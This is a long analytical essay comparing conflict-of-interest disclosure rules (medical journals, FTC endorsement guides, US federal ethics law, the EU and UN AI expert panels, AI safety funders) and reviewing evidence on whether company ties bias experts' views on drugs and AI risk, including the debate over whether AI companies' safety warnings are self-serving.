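Researchers who publish in medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain when US advertisers must reveal a tie to someone who praises their product. Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title makes it a crime for federal employees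 to work on certain matters in which they have a financial interest.

Two newer rules concern AI directly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the terms for a scientific panel of 60 experts who help enforce the EU's AI Act. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) governs a UN panel of 40 experts who write a yearly report on AI.

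| Rule | Who declares | Which interests | Does the public see them? | What follows | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Authors, reviewers and editors | Anything that might seem to bias the work, with no minimum sum | Yes for authors, with the article | Readers judge, and conflicted reviewers and editors withdraw | The journal |
| Federal Trade Commission | Advertisers and endorsers | Unexpected ties that could affect an endorsement's credibility | Yes, with the endorsement | The audience judges | The commission |
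| U.S. Code, section 208 | Federal employees who want a waiver | Financial interests, except those the ethics office exempts as too small or remote | Only waivers, on request | The employee stays out of the matter | Federal prosecutors |
| European Commission | Applicants and members | Shares above €10,000 or 5% of votes, recent posts, research support, family interests | Yes, for members | Rejection, restrictions or dismissal | The Commission |
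| UN General Assembly | Candidates and members | All conflicts of interest, with no minimum sum | Not required | Not specified | Not specified |

### Interests or conflicts?

The UN requires candidates to disclose "all conflicts of interest", which may be financial, professional or personal, but it leaves them to decide what counts as a conflict. A candidate who is sure that her shares would never sway her could honestly leave them out.

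The EU avoids this problem by collecting interests and deciding for itself which of them are conflicts. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) requires applicants to list relevant jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, board seats and research support from the past five years. They must also declare patents, expert testimony, and any interests of a spouse, parent or child that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence. Current shareholdings must be declared if they are worth more than €10,000 in one company or carry at least 5% of its votes.

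An expert with €9,000 in each of ten AI companies would hold €90,000 in shares without passing the limit in any of them. Only a final catch-all question, about anything else that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence, would cover those shares. The 5% test matters mainly for start-ups. An expert who owns 5% of a company worth €100,000 must declare the stake, even though it is worth only €5,000.

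Medical authors have no such minimum. In an earlier version of its form, ICMJE (2020) told them to report financial relationships "regardless of amount" from the 36 months before publication. The European Association of Science Editors' (EASE) *Declaration of competing interests* uses the same period and advises authors to declare a relationship if they are in doubt. ICMJE also counts rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs as possible conflicts. By that standard, an AI researcher who has predicted disaster for ten years might have something to declare even without a financial interest.

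These duties apply to every type of manuscript, from clinical trials to opinion pieces. Authors must also name their sponsors and explain the sponsors' role in the design, analysis and writing. If Epoch had submitted its FrontierMath paper to a journal with these rules, it would have had to name OpenAI or withdraw the paper.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a simpler rule. Its 2024 paper template required authors to declare funding for the work and related financial activities outside it. Authors add the declaration to the final paper and leave it out of the anonymous version that reviewers read. But much writing about AI risk appears on blogs, company websites and preprint servers, where no editor requires a declaration.

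Section 208, by contrast, is mainly a recusal rule. A federal employee may not take a substantial part in a particular matter, such as a contract or an investigation, if he knows he has a financial interest in it. The interests of his spouse, minor children and business partners count as his own. So do those of any organisation where he is an officer, director, trustee or employee, which is why Paul Christiano's seat at the OpenAI Foundation restricts his government work. A prospective employer's interests also count once he starts negotiating for a job. The section does not list unpaid advisory roles, so an official who only advised an AI company, without pay or shares, might fall outside it, though other ethics rules could still apply.

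### After the declaration

Article 68 of the EU AI Act requires every panel member's declaration to be public. The Commission publishes the declarations but asks search engines not to show them. Someone who sees a panel member's name on an open letter and looks her up will probably miss her declaration, unless they already know about the panel and go to its page.

The Commission can reject an applicant because of a conflict, or appoint her and bar her from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. It can dismiss a member who no longer meets the independence requirements. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. The regulation limits this ban to relationships that could affect a member's independence, although the call for applicants, read literally, would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT. A former OpenAI employee can join, even with a large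 shareholding, if the Commission decides it can manage the conflict.

The UN resolution has no comparable procedure. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel's first report named its donors without giving amounts and included no declarations of interest by individual members. They wanted published declarations and a standing committee with rules for recusal, but did not accuse anyone of bias.

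Other international bodies handle experts' declarations of interests in different ways. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential but has a committee review them. The UN's AI panel could do the same without publishing anyone's finances, although outsiders would then have to trust the committee.

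Tucker and colleagues also disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, added that it had received a grant from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the panel.

US officials can apply for a waiver from section 208. The official who appointed them may grant one after deciding that the interest is too small to matter or, for a member of a federal advisory committee, that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The public can request a copy of the waiver, but agencies may withhold parts of it.

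Section 208 carries criminal penalties, but prosecutions are rare. A tracker's page on the law, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, showed two by August of the 2026 fiscal year. The low number could mean that most officials obey the law, that prosecutors struggle to prove what an official knew, or that agencies deal with most breaches themselves. Medical journals have weaker penalties. They treat a deliberate omission as misconduct, but the heart-stent articles mentioned earlier suggest that authors often declare their ties inconsistently.

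### Why advertising rules seldom cover a signature

Under the Federal Trade Commission's guides, a "material connection" is a tie between an endorser and a seller that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. It can be money, free products, early access, or a family or personal relationship. The advertiser and endorser need to disclose it if a significant minority of the audience does not know about or expect it.

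In one of the commission's examples, which is close to the case of an AI adviser with shares, a physician who owns part of a company praises its anti-snoring product in a television advertisement. The advertisement need not mention her fee if it is reasonable, because viewers expect the company to pay her. It must disclose her ownership stake, which viewers do not expect, though it need not give every detail. The disclosure also has to be hard to miss, so a note on an influencer's profile page is not enough. By that standard, an AI adviser's shares should be disclosed beside the endorsement rather than in a biography elsewhere.

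The guides apply only to promotional messages for a product, but they define "product" to include a company or an industry. If an AI company's advertisement quoted praise from a safety researcher who owned shares in the company, the company would have to disclose those shares. It would also need to make sure she had the expertise the advertisement implied and had examined the product as thoroughly as such an expert normally would. A professor who had read only the company's press release could not properly vouch for the safety of its model.

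The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement does not promote a product, so signing it is very different from making the kind of endorsement the Federal Trade Commission's guides cover. The guides concern an endorser's connection to the seller of whatever she is endorsing. A signatory's shares connect her to an AI company, but the centre is not selling that company's models. The commission's authority also generally does not extend to genuine charities, and US courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising.

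Statements that attack a company fit the guides' definition of an endorsement even less. The commission says a paid negative review of a competitor is not an endorsement, although it can still be illegally deceptive. If xAI had secretly paid people to sign the November statement against Anthropic, the commission might have had grounds to act, but there is no sign that anyone did. The guides would not have required a signatory who happened to own xAI shares to disclose them.

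The rules fit praise on a book jacket better, because it helps to sell a product, as an ordinary endorsement does. It is less clear whether a donation to MIRI by Vitalik Buterin, who praised its book, would count as a material connection, because the commission's examples mostly concern benefits the endorser receives.

FrontierMath resembles another example in the guides, in which a drug company pays much of the cost of a study that an outside organisation designs and runs, then cites the findings in an advertisement. The company should disclose the payment even though it did not control the study. OpenAI likewise publicised o3's score on FrontierMath, which it had paid Epoch to build. Unlike the drug company, though, OpenAI ran the test itself, and it is debatable whether announcing a new model counts as advertising.

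The guides also discuss a website that ranks headphones. Taking money for higher rankings is unacceptable even if the site discloses it, and the site should clearly disclose any other payments from manufacturers it ranks. By analogy, a company like Gray Swan, which ranks AI models and sells services to some of their developers, should disclose those sales beside the ranking.

The guides are the commission's interpretation of the law, not a separate law. If the commission finds a breach, it can act under its general power against deceptive practices, and the advertiser, the endorser and any public relations firm involved may all be liable.

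### Rules that AI safety funders set for themselves

Funders of AI safety research ask their own staff about friendships and romantic relationships more directly than most of these official rules require. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be disclosing the conflict to the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case.

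Staff must also disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse. They may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The foundation now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead. In 2017, however, Holden Karnofsky's board seat was central to the foundation's case for funding OpenAI.

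Coefficient Giving publishes a summary of this policy but not the staff's lists. It used to publish more, but according to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the foundation stopped including relationships in its public grant descriptions by default in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant. It also removed most of the earlier disclosures because it thought some of them unnecessarily invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. The policy made an exception for ties that had already attracted public discussion or were important to the case for a grant.

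The charity evaluator GiveWell still publishes such ties. Its *Relationship Disclosures* explains that two trustees who help choose part of Anthropic's board also lead organisations that GiveWell may have to make decisions about. Daniela Amodei, who sits on both GiveWell's and Anthropic's boards, stays out of GiveWell board decisions about the trustees and their organisations. Donors can then judge whether the recusal is sufficient, which they can't do when a foundation keeps such information internal.

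A draft policy that the Long-Term Future Fund posted online was more permissive about recusal. The fund's managers expected to give much of the fund's money to people they already knew, so they decided that relatively few conflicts should block a grant or require complete recusal. Instead, they aimed to disclose all relevant conflicts when they recommended a grant. The draft extended an older policy that was stricter about a manager's "own organization". Managers could not propose grants to it and could take part in decisions about it only to argue against it.

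Besides employers, that older definition included organisations that a manager had left in the past 12 months, reasonably expected to join, or advised in a role similar to a board member's. It therefore covered the influential unpaid advisers whom section 208 leaves out.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommenders help Jaan Tallinn and other donors decide on grants. In one earlier round, recommenders declared their conflicts and voted on how to treat them. A conflicted recommender could answer questions about a group but not join the rest of the discussion or allocate money to it. One participant thought the exclusion mattered less than it seemed, because grants depended on the most enthusiastic recommenders rather than a majority vote, so someone else could still fund a group whose friend had to stay out.

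### What public pages show about advisers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) named six of the round's twelve recommenders. The other six had not agreed to be identified, so outsiders could not check their ties.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was one of the six named recommenders, so readers of his articles on Anthropic can learn that he once helped to allocate money from one of its investors. He still criticised the company harshly.

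The EU and UN panels name all their members. The table compares the information on three public pages about people who advise on AI policy or funding.

| Page | Other posts | Pay | Shares | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's panel page, updated 5 November 2026 | In a linked file | No separate question on the declaration form | In the linked file, if above the threshold | Two-year term, with dates of past posts in the file |
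| United Nations' *Panel Members*, entry for Yoshua Bengio | Three current or past roles | No | No | No dates for the roles |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommenders, 2024 | No | No | No | Year of the round |

The EU's page is the most informative of the three, but readers have to open a second document to see the details. The UN's short biographies list the obvious professional interests and little else. Bengio's entry lists him as a professor in Montreal, co-president of LawZero and founder of Mila, but does not show whether he owns shares in an AI company.

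The nonprofit GovAI shows on its team page which affiliates work at Google DeepMind. Any organisation could also add a line on each adviser's pay and shares, like the one in Dan Hendrycks's conference biography.

An organisation may also have a good conflict-of-interest policy that it hasn't published on its website. After the blogger Jeff Kaufman compared several charities' conflict rules, the director of operations at Charity Entrepreneurship replied that the charity had a policy in its staff handbook. He promised to publish it, and the charity later did.

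### An adviser who owns shares

Suppose a computer scientist advises a safety group without pay and owns €50,000 of shares in a frontier AI company. The group publishes a statement calling for compulsory safety tests, and she signs it. She may lose money if the tests are expensive, or gain if they hurt the company's rivals more than the company.

| What else she does | Would her shares become public? |
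|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Publishes the statement as an article in a journal that follows the medical editors' rules | Yes, with the article |
| Lets the AI company quote her praise in an advertisement | Yes, in the advertisement |
| Joins a US federal advisory committee | Perhaps, if she needs a waiver and someone requests it |
| Joins the EU's scientific panel | Yes, in her declaration |
| Joins the UN's scientific panel | Not necessarily, even if she tells the UN |
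| Investigates grants for Coefficient Giving | No, but the foundation would know |

If she has no other role, no disclosure rule applies, because she is not writing a medical paper, advertising a product or working for a government. Even if she joined the EU panel, her declaration would not appear beside her signature. If her shares were worth only €9,000, she might not have to declare them to the panel at all.

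The group could solve most of this by asking on its sign-up form, "Do you own shares worth more than €10,000 in an AI company?" and printing "owns AI shares" next to the name of anyone who says yes. Organisers already collect titles and affiliations and confirm signatures by email, so this would take little extra work. They could not easily check the answers, but a signatory who lied would risk embarrassment if someone found out.

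A question about shares would not reveal her advisory role, which may matter more to readers because it ties her to the group that wrote the statement. The form would need a second question about ties to the organiser. Friendships and career hopes are harder to capture on a short form, and most people would probably refuse to list them in public.

### Objections to stricter rules

Open Philanthropy's concern about privacy is strongest for personal relationships, since a grant investigator's former partner did not choose to appear in a public record. The EU's form raises a similar problem, because applicants may have to declare interests that belong to their parents or children and warn those relatives that the Commission will publish them. Publishing an expert's own shareholdings is much easier to justify, and readers do not need to know their exact value. For romances and friendships, a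 confidential declaration to someone who can order a recusal may be better than publication.

Long forms can also obscure important interests. One respondent to an ICMJE consultation supported listing all relationships but thought the committee's form was so detailed that it might reduce transparency. A reader going through 30 travel grants may overlook one large shareholding. Thresholds reduce this problem, though they leave some smaller interests undisclosed. The burden should also fit the role. A two-year post advising a regulator can justify several pages of questions, but few people would answer them to sign a one-sentence statement.

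Strict rules may also leave organisations with fewer experts to choose from. Open Philanthropy argued that it would lose some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every grant involving a personal connection. This is plausible in a field as small as AI alignment, but organisations can require people to disclose connections without excluding them. Disclosure can also deter people, and some of the six anonymous recommenders might have refused to take part if the fund had insisted on naming them. However, the EU filled all 60 seats on its panel while requiring public declarations, and its members include well-known alignment researchers such as Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave. It is not known how many good candidates the requirement discouraged from applying.

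Opponents can also use declarations to attack an expert. According to the United Nations, during its debate on appointing the AI panel, Ukraine's representative raised a possible conflict of interest over the expert nominated by Russia, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Ukraine was at war with Russia and had other reasons to object, but that did not make the links irrelevant. Organisations can limit unfair attacks by explaining, as the European Commission does to applicants, that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict.

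Opponents can also exploit secrecy. Pirate Wires could present Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan as a discovery because many people following the debate had not known about it. Regulators face a legal risk too. In its submission *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that AI companies would successfully challenge decisions in court if the EU's experts were not objectively impartial. The council cited a recent pharmaceuticals case as a precedent. It concluded that the Commission could not simply "actively manage" conflicts on the panel, because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to gain indirect influence. Under a rule that strict, the Commission would have to turn away some experts it now admits with restrictions.

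## Do experts with company ties judge differently from those without?

In medicine, experts with company ties reach conclusions that favour the company somewhat more often than other experts do. Researchers have measured this in thousands of drug trials and in hundreds of guidelines, opinion pieces and committee votes. They usually can't tell whether the money changed anyone's mind or whether companies chose experts who already agreed. Almost no evidence of this kind exists for AI, where critics also make an unusual accusation, that people with company ties exaggerate the dangers of the companies' products.

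### Who pays for a drug trial

Researchers usually study sponsorship by collecting published trials of a treatment, sorting them by who paid, and counting how many favoured the product. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and others combined 75 such studies in a review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those studies covered more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 60% of independent trials reached a favourable conclusion, about 80% of sponsored ones would.

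The evidence on side effects is less clear. An earlier edition of the review combined 48 studies and found that sponsored trials were less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. The 2017 edition's estimate for harms was too imprecise to show a difference either way.

Lundh and his colleagues found that sponsored trials did no worse than others on most standard checks for bias, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But a company can still get a flattering result by testing its drug against too low a dose of a competing drug, which these checks would miss. They also found that conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored trials. Even if companies pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed, that would not explain this mismatch.

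*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers newer trials with at least some company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only company funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. Favourable results were therefore only 1.15 times as common in the first group, though the study's odds ratio of 2.9 could be misread as almost three times. The sample may also overrepresent favourable results, because it includes only highly cited trials and doctors may cite a trial less if the drug fails.

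The gap can be wider outside medicine. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. These numbers are small, so a few more studies could have changed the estimate a lot.

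### Guidelines, opinion pieces and votes

Signatories and advisers in AI alignment mostly offer opinions, so a better comparison is a 2020 review in the medical journal BMJ by Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and others. They combined 21 studies of documents in which experts recommend for or against a treatment. The table shows how many times as likely the documents were to favour a treatment when their authors had financial conflicts of interest as when they had none.

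| Type of document | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

A relative risk of 1 means no difference. The interval for each type of document includes 1, so only the combined estimate is reasonably secure. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites the result for guidelines and concludes that the influence of conflicts on recommendations is still uncertain. Opinion pieces, the closest medical equivalent to a public statement on AI, have the largest and least precise estimate. The documents in the review also differed in other ways, such as which drugs they discussed.

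Undeclared ties can make the difference look smaller than it is. The same guide to guidelines cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. Suppose experts with ties recommend a drug 60% of the time and experts without ties 40% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. If a third of the supposedly independent experts have undeclared ties, their group will recommend it 47% of the time, and the measured ratio will fall to 1.3.

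In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15,739 votes cast between 1997 and 2011 by 1,379 members of the committees that advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs. Members whose only financial ties were to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the usual odds of voting in its favour, which would raise a 50% chance of a favourable vote to 60%. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no reliable difference.

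The effect was largest among members who sat on an advisory board for that company and none of its competitors. Their odds of voting in the company's favor were almost five times the usual odds, enough to raise a 50% chance to 83%. This fits the Institute of Medicine's view that a lasting advisory role is more worrying than a single speaking fee.

An AI researcher funded by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might therefore judge their models more fairly than someone who advises only one of them. But ties to rivals cancel out only on questions where the rivals' interests conflict. Drug companies compete over which drug the FDA approves, while AI companies may all want to avoid an expensive testing law. On that question, a researcher with ties to all three companies could be more biased than one with a single tie.

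Some people with no company ties of their own depend on organisations that have them. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) checked whether industry funded the advocacy groups in which patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees were active. They point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives than to the committees' scientists. A researcher at an AI safety group whose main donor holds Anthropic shares is in a similar position, and an ordinary question about personal finances would not reveal the connection.

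### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Suppose 50 of 100 experts like a new drug, and the manufacturer hires 20 of those 50 as advisers. All 20 advisers then favour the drug, compared with 30 of the other 80 experts (38%), even though nobody has changed their mind.

Pham-Kanter's results could also reflect selection rather than loyalty. A company presumably invites people onto its advisory board because they think well of its work, so they would probably have voted in its favor anyway. Competing companies that hire the same expert are more likely to do so for the expert's skill than because the expert likes one company's drug.

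Researchers could follow the same experts over time to see whether ties to a company change their views or the company chooses experts who already agree with it. Influence is more plausible if an expert was neutral about a company's drugs for ten years and became enthusiastic a year after joining its board than if the expert was enthusiastic all along. Even then, the expert may have learned something on the board that would have convinced anybody.

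Selection is a problem for the audience even if every expert is honest. The 20 advisers in the example sincerely like the drug, but someone who hears only from them will think the whole profession does. An adviser who sells their shares removes a possible influence on their judgement, but the company still picked them for agreeing with it. To deal with selection, someone other than the company has to choose the expert.

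### Company money in AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They looked up computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of those whose funding they could trace, a little over half had received money directly from large technology companies. The figure covers a few rich departments around 2020 and does not measure whether the recipients reached different conclusions from their colleagues.

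A 2025 study by Ilan Strauss and others, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, comes closer to addressing that question. They compared papers on safety and reliability by five leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with papers by six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They paid less attention to problems that arise once people are using the models, such as bias. Research on addictive features, misinformation and copyright was scarce.

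This shows that companies study some dangers more than others, though they may be working on the problems their staff can solve. An alignment researcher needs access to a model's internal workings, which companies have and most universities lack. But companies have the best records of how people use their products, so a lack of data does not explain why they publish so little about that use.

The nearest good evidence on disclosure is about social media research. Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues reported in 2026 that about half of the social media research in top journals had industry ties that authors could have declared, and that most of those ties were not declared. Research by people with ties also focused less on the effects of the platforms' own design. Many of the same companies fund AI research, but AI papers may have different rates of disclosure.

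### The charge that warnings serve the companies

In medicine, people worry that a company's experts will overstate the safety of its product. In September 2026, the accusation in AI was that company experts were overstating the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

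David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggested that the companies wanted to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight, just when they needed to raise money on the stock market. But an Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

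The journalist Judd Legum (2026) made the charge in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, published in his newsletter Oligarch Watch. He called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. He noted that Chinese companies offered many of the same capabilities for much less. He also quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking over their planned share sales and wanted the government "to ban the competing open source products".

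Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, has a different complaint. She told the AP that talk of existential risk was taking priority over present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons that kill people. Someone can believe this without thinking the warnings are insincere.

Some of the critics disagree about who would benefit. McNamee believes the companies want safety rules to get rid of cheap rivals, many of them Chinese. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. A slowdown that bound only American companies would help their Chinese rivals, while a ban on freely available models would hurt them, so judging the charge requires the details of the rule a company is asking for.

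### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the critics in October. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that scaring the public would be a very stupid way to make money. Alexander has a prior commitment of his own, having helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development can end in human extinction. He worked on it with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees he cites as evidence.

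His argument about dates is strong. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a long debate with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. A 62-page transcript survives. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI and told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

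Amodei was already worried about AI in 2013, eight years before he founded Anthropic, so he cannot have invented the worry to sell shares in the company. He started the company partly because of that worry, so selection explains the link between his job and his opinions better than influence does. But a sincere, long-held belief can still be convenient, and his record from 2013 doesn't show whether he would have published the same proposals in September 2026 if Anthropic had not been about to go public.

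The argument works less well for Musk. He had warned about AI for many years, but Legum reports that he first called Coxon's resignation a "psy op" and a probable setup. Within days he roughly agreed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also sells computing power to Anthropic.

Alexander's examples of independent experts vary in quality. Yoshua Bengio is a good one, since he has spent most of his career at a university. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google for ten years before he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. Alexander says Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit, but Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board a month before the essay appeared. His views long predate the appointment, so they still count, but he no longer belongs on a list of people without company ties.

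Kokotajlo and Coxon had financial reasons to keep quiet. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he thought refusing might cost him about $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than they did in private. If so, the companies were understating their fears in public rather than exaggerating them. But people who resign in protest are among the most worried, so their views don't represent those of the colleagues who stayed.

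People who are less worried about AI also have financial interests. Alexander mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Sacks, a venture capitalist, may also gain from fast progress. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

### A survey of 1,580 researchers

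Alexander's best evidence that outsiders are worried is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. By Alexander's account, most were academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

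AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls its survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38% to 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Most respondents were therefore uncertain rather than convinced of disaster, and much less alarmed than Coxon or Kokotajlo.

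The project's method, which barely changed between the two years, is better than most. Open letters attract people who already agree with them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that in 2023 the team instead wrote individually to about 20,000 authors, everyone it could reach from six publication venues. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Respondents received $50 to give people without strong feelings a reason to take part.

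About 15% of those contacted in 2023 answered. The rate must have been lower in 2024, since AI Impacts reports that tens of thousands of people did not respond. If there were at least 20,000 of them, the 1,580 respondents were under 8% of those contacted. If half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but people with that view were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the share among everyone contacted would be a third. If they were three times as likely, it would be a quarter.

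A commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought a threefold effect implausibly large, because the invitation gave people so little reason to expect questions about risk. Some people did learn what the survey asked before deciding whether to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined after reading the questions, and told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part why they had done so, and two of the 12 who gave a reason mentioned objections to what such research might lead to.

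The best check on this problem comes from 2023, when AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people, and so had no cause to promote. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This makes it very unlikely that activists produced the result by answering in disproportionate numbers. It is only weak evidence that 5% is correct, because these respondents had hardly considered the question. AI Impacts also warns that experts' forecasts are unreliable and change with the wording of the questions.

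### What the survey says about company ties

AI Impacts also compared respondents by employer. In 2023, respondents in industry and in universities both had median estimates of at least 5%. That counts against the idea that companies are the source of the fear, but the comparison is crude because "industry" includes a bank's machine learning team as well as OpenAI, and the two medians could still differ considerably.

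Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as company staff therefore goes beyond what the survey shows. To test it, researchers would have to ask employees of frontier AI companies and university researchers the same question, and record who owned shares. They could then see whether the company staff were more worried, and whether any difference disappeared among people who had held the same views before they were hired.

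A university post doesn't guarantee independence either. If the pattern that Abdalla and Abdalla found at four universities is at all common, many of the academics in the survey have received money from technology companies. This would undermine Alexander's argument only if the money made professors more frightened of AI, and a grant from a company that sells AI seems at least as likely to make them less frightened.

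The survey's funding also matters. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that it has little incentive to please donors because money for this work has been easy to find, and that it spent much of the survey's funding on payments to reduce bias. The FAQ does not name the donors. AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the main donors to both have invested in Anthropic. Some of the 2022 invitations also carried MIRI's logo.

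These ties give AI Impacts a reason to welcome alarming answers, but it would have trouble producing them on purpose. It has asked nearly the same questions since 2016, when MIRI was much less famous and Anthropic did not exist. The median answer for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% that year. In 2022, the choice of logo made no systematic difference to how many people replied. The project has also published a reanalysis of the 2023 data along with the code, so critics can check the calculations. It would be harder for them to correct for the choice of questions, which Dietterich objected to.

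Opinion may have moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Asking about a slowdown is a more demanding test than asking about probabilities, because researchers could lose jobs and funding if development slowed.

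### Which parts of the charge survive

AI companies did not invent the danger to sell their products. Amodei's 2013 debate and the 2016 survey came before the companies had those products, and thousands of researchers who gain nothing from Anthropic's share price consider the danger a serious possibility.

The suspicion that companies use a real worry to their advantage is harder to dismiss. Alexander thinks this would be a foolish strategy, and some evidence supports him. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of everything happening with AI safety, so the alarm apparently held the company back. But Anthropic's share sale succeeded two months later. Investors may have ignored its warnings, or taken them as a sign of how powerful its models were.

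We can test McNamee's version against what the companies ask for. A company that mainly wants protection would want rules that burden weaker and cheaper models, or licences that only a large firm can afford. McNamee cited no proposal by Anthropic or OpenAI to ban open models, and Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators with access like an employee's, which would burden Anthropic too. Legum's complaint that Anthropic was not slowing down is easier to support, although competitive pressure could explain that as well as insincerity could.

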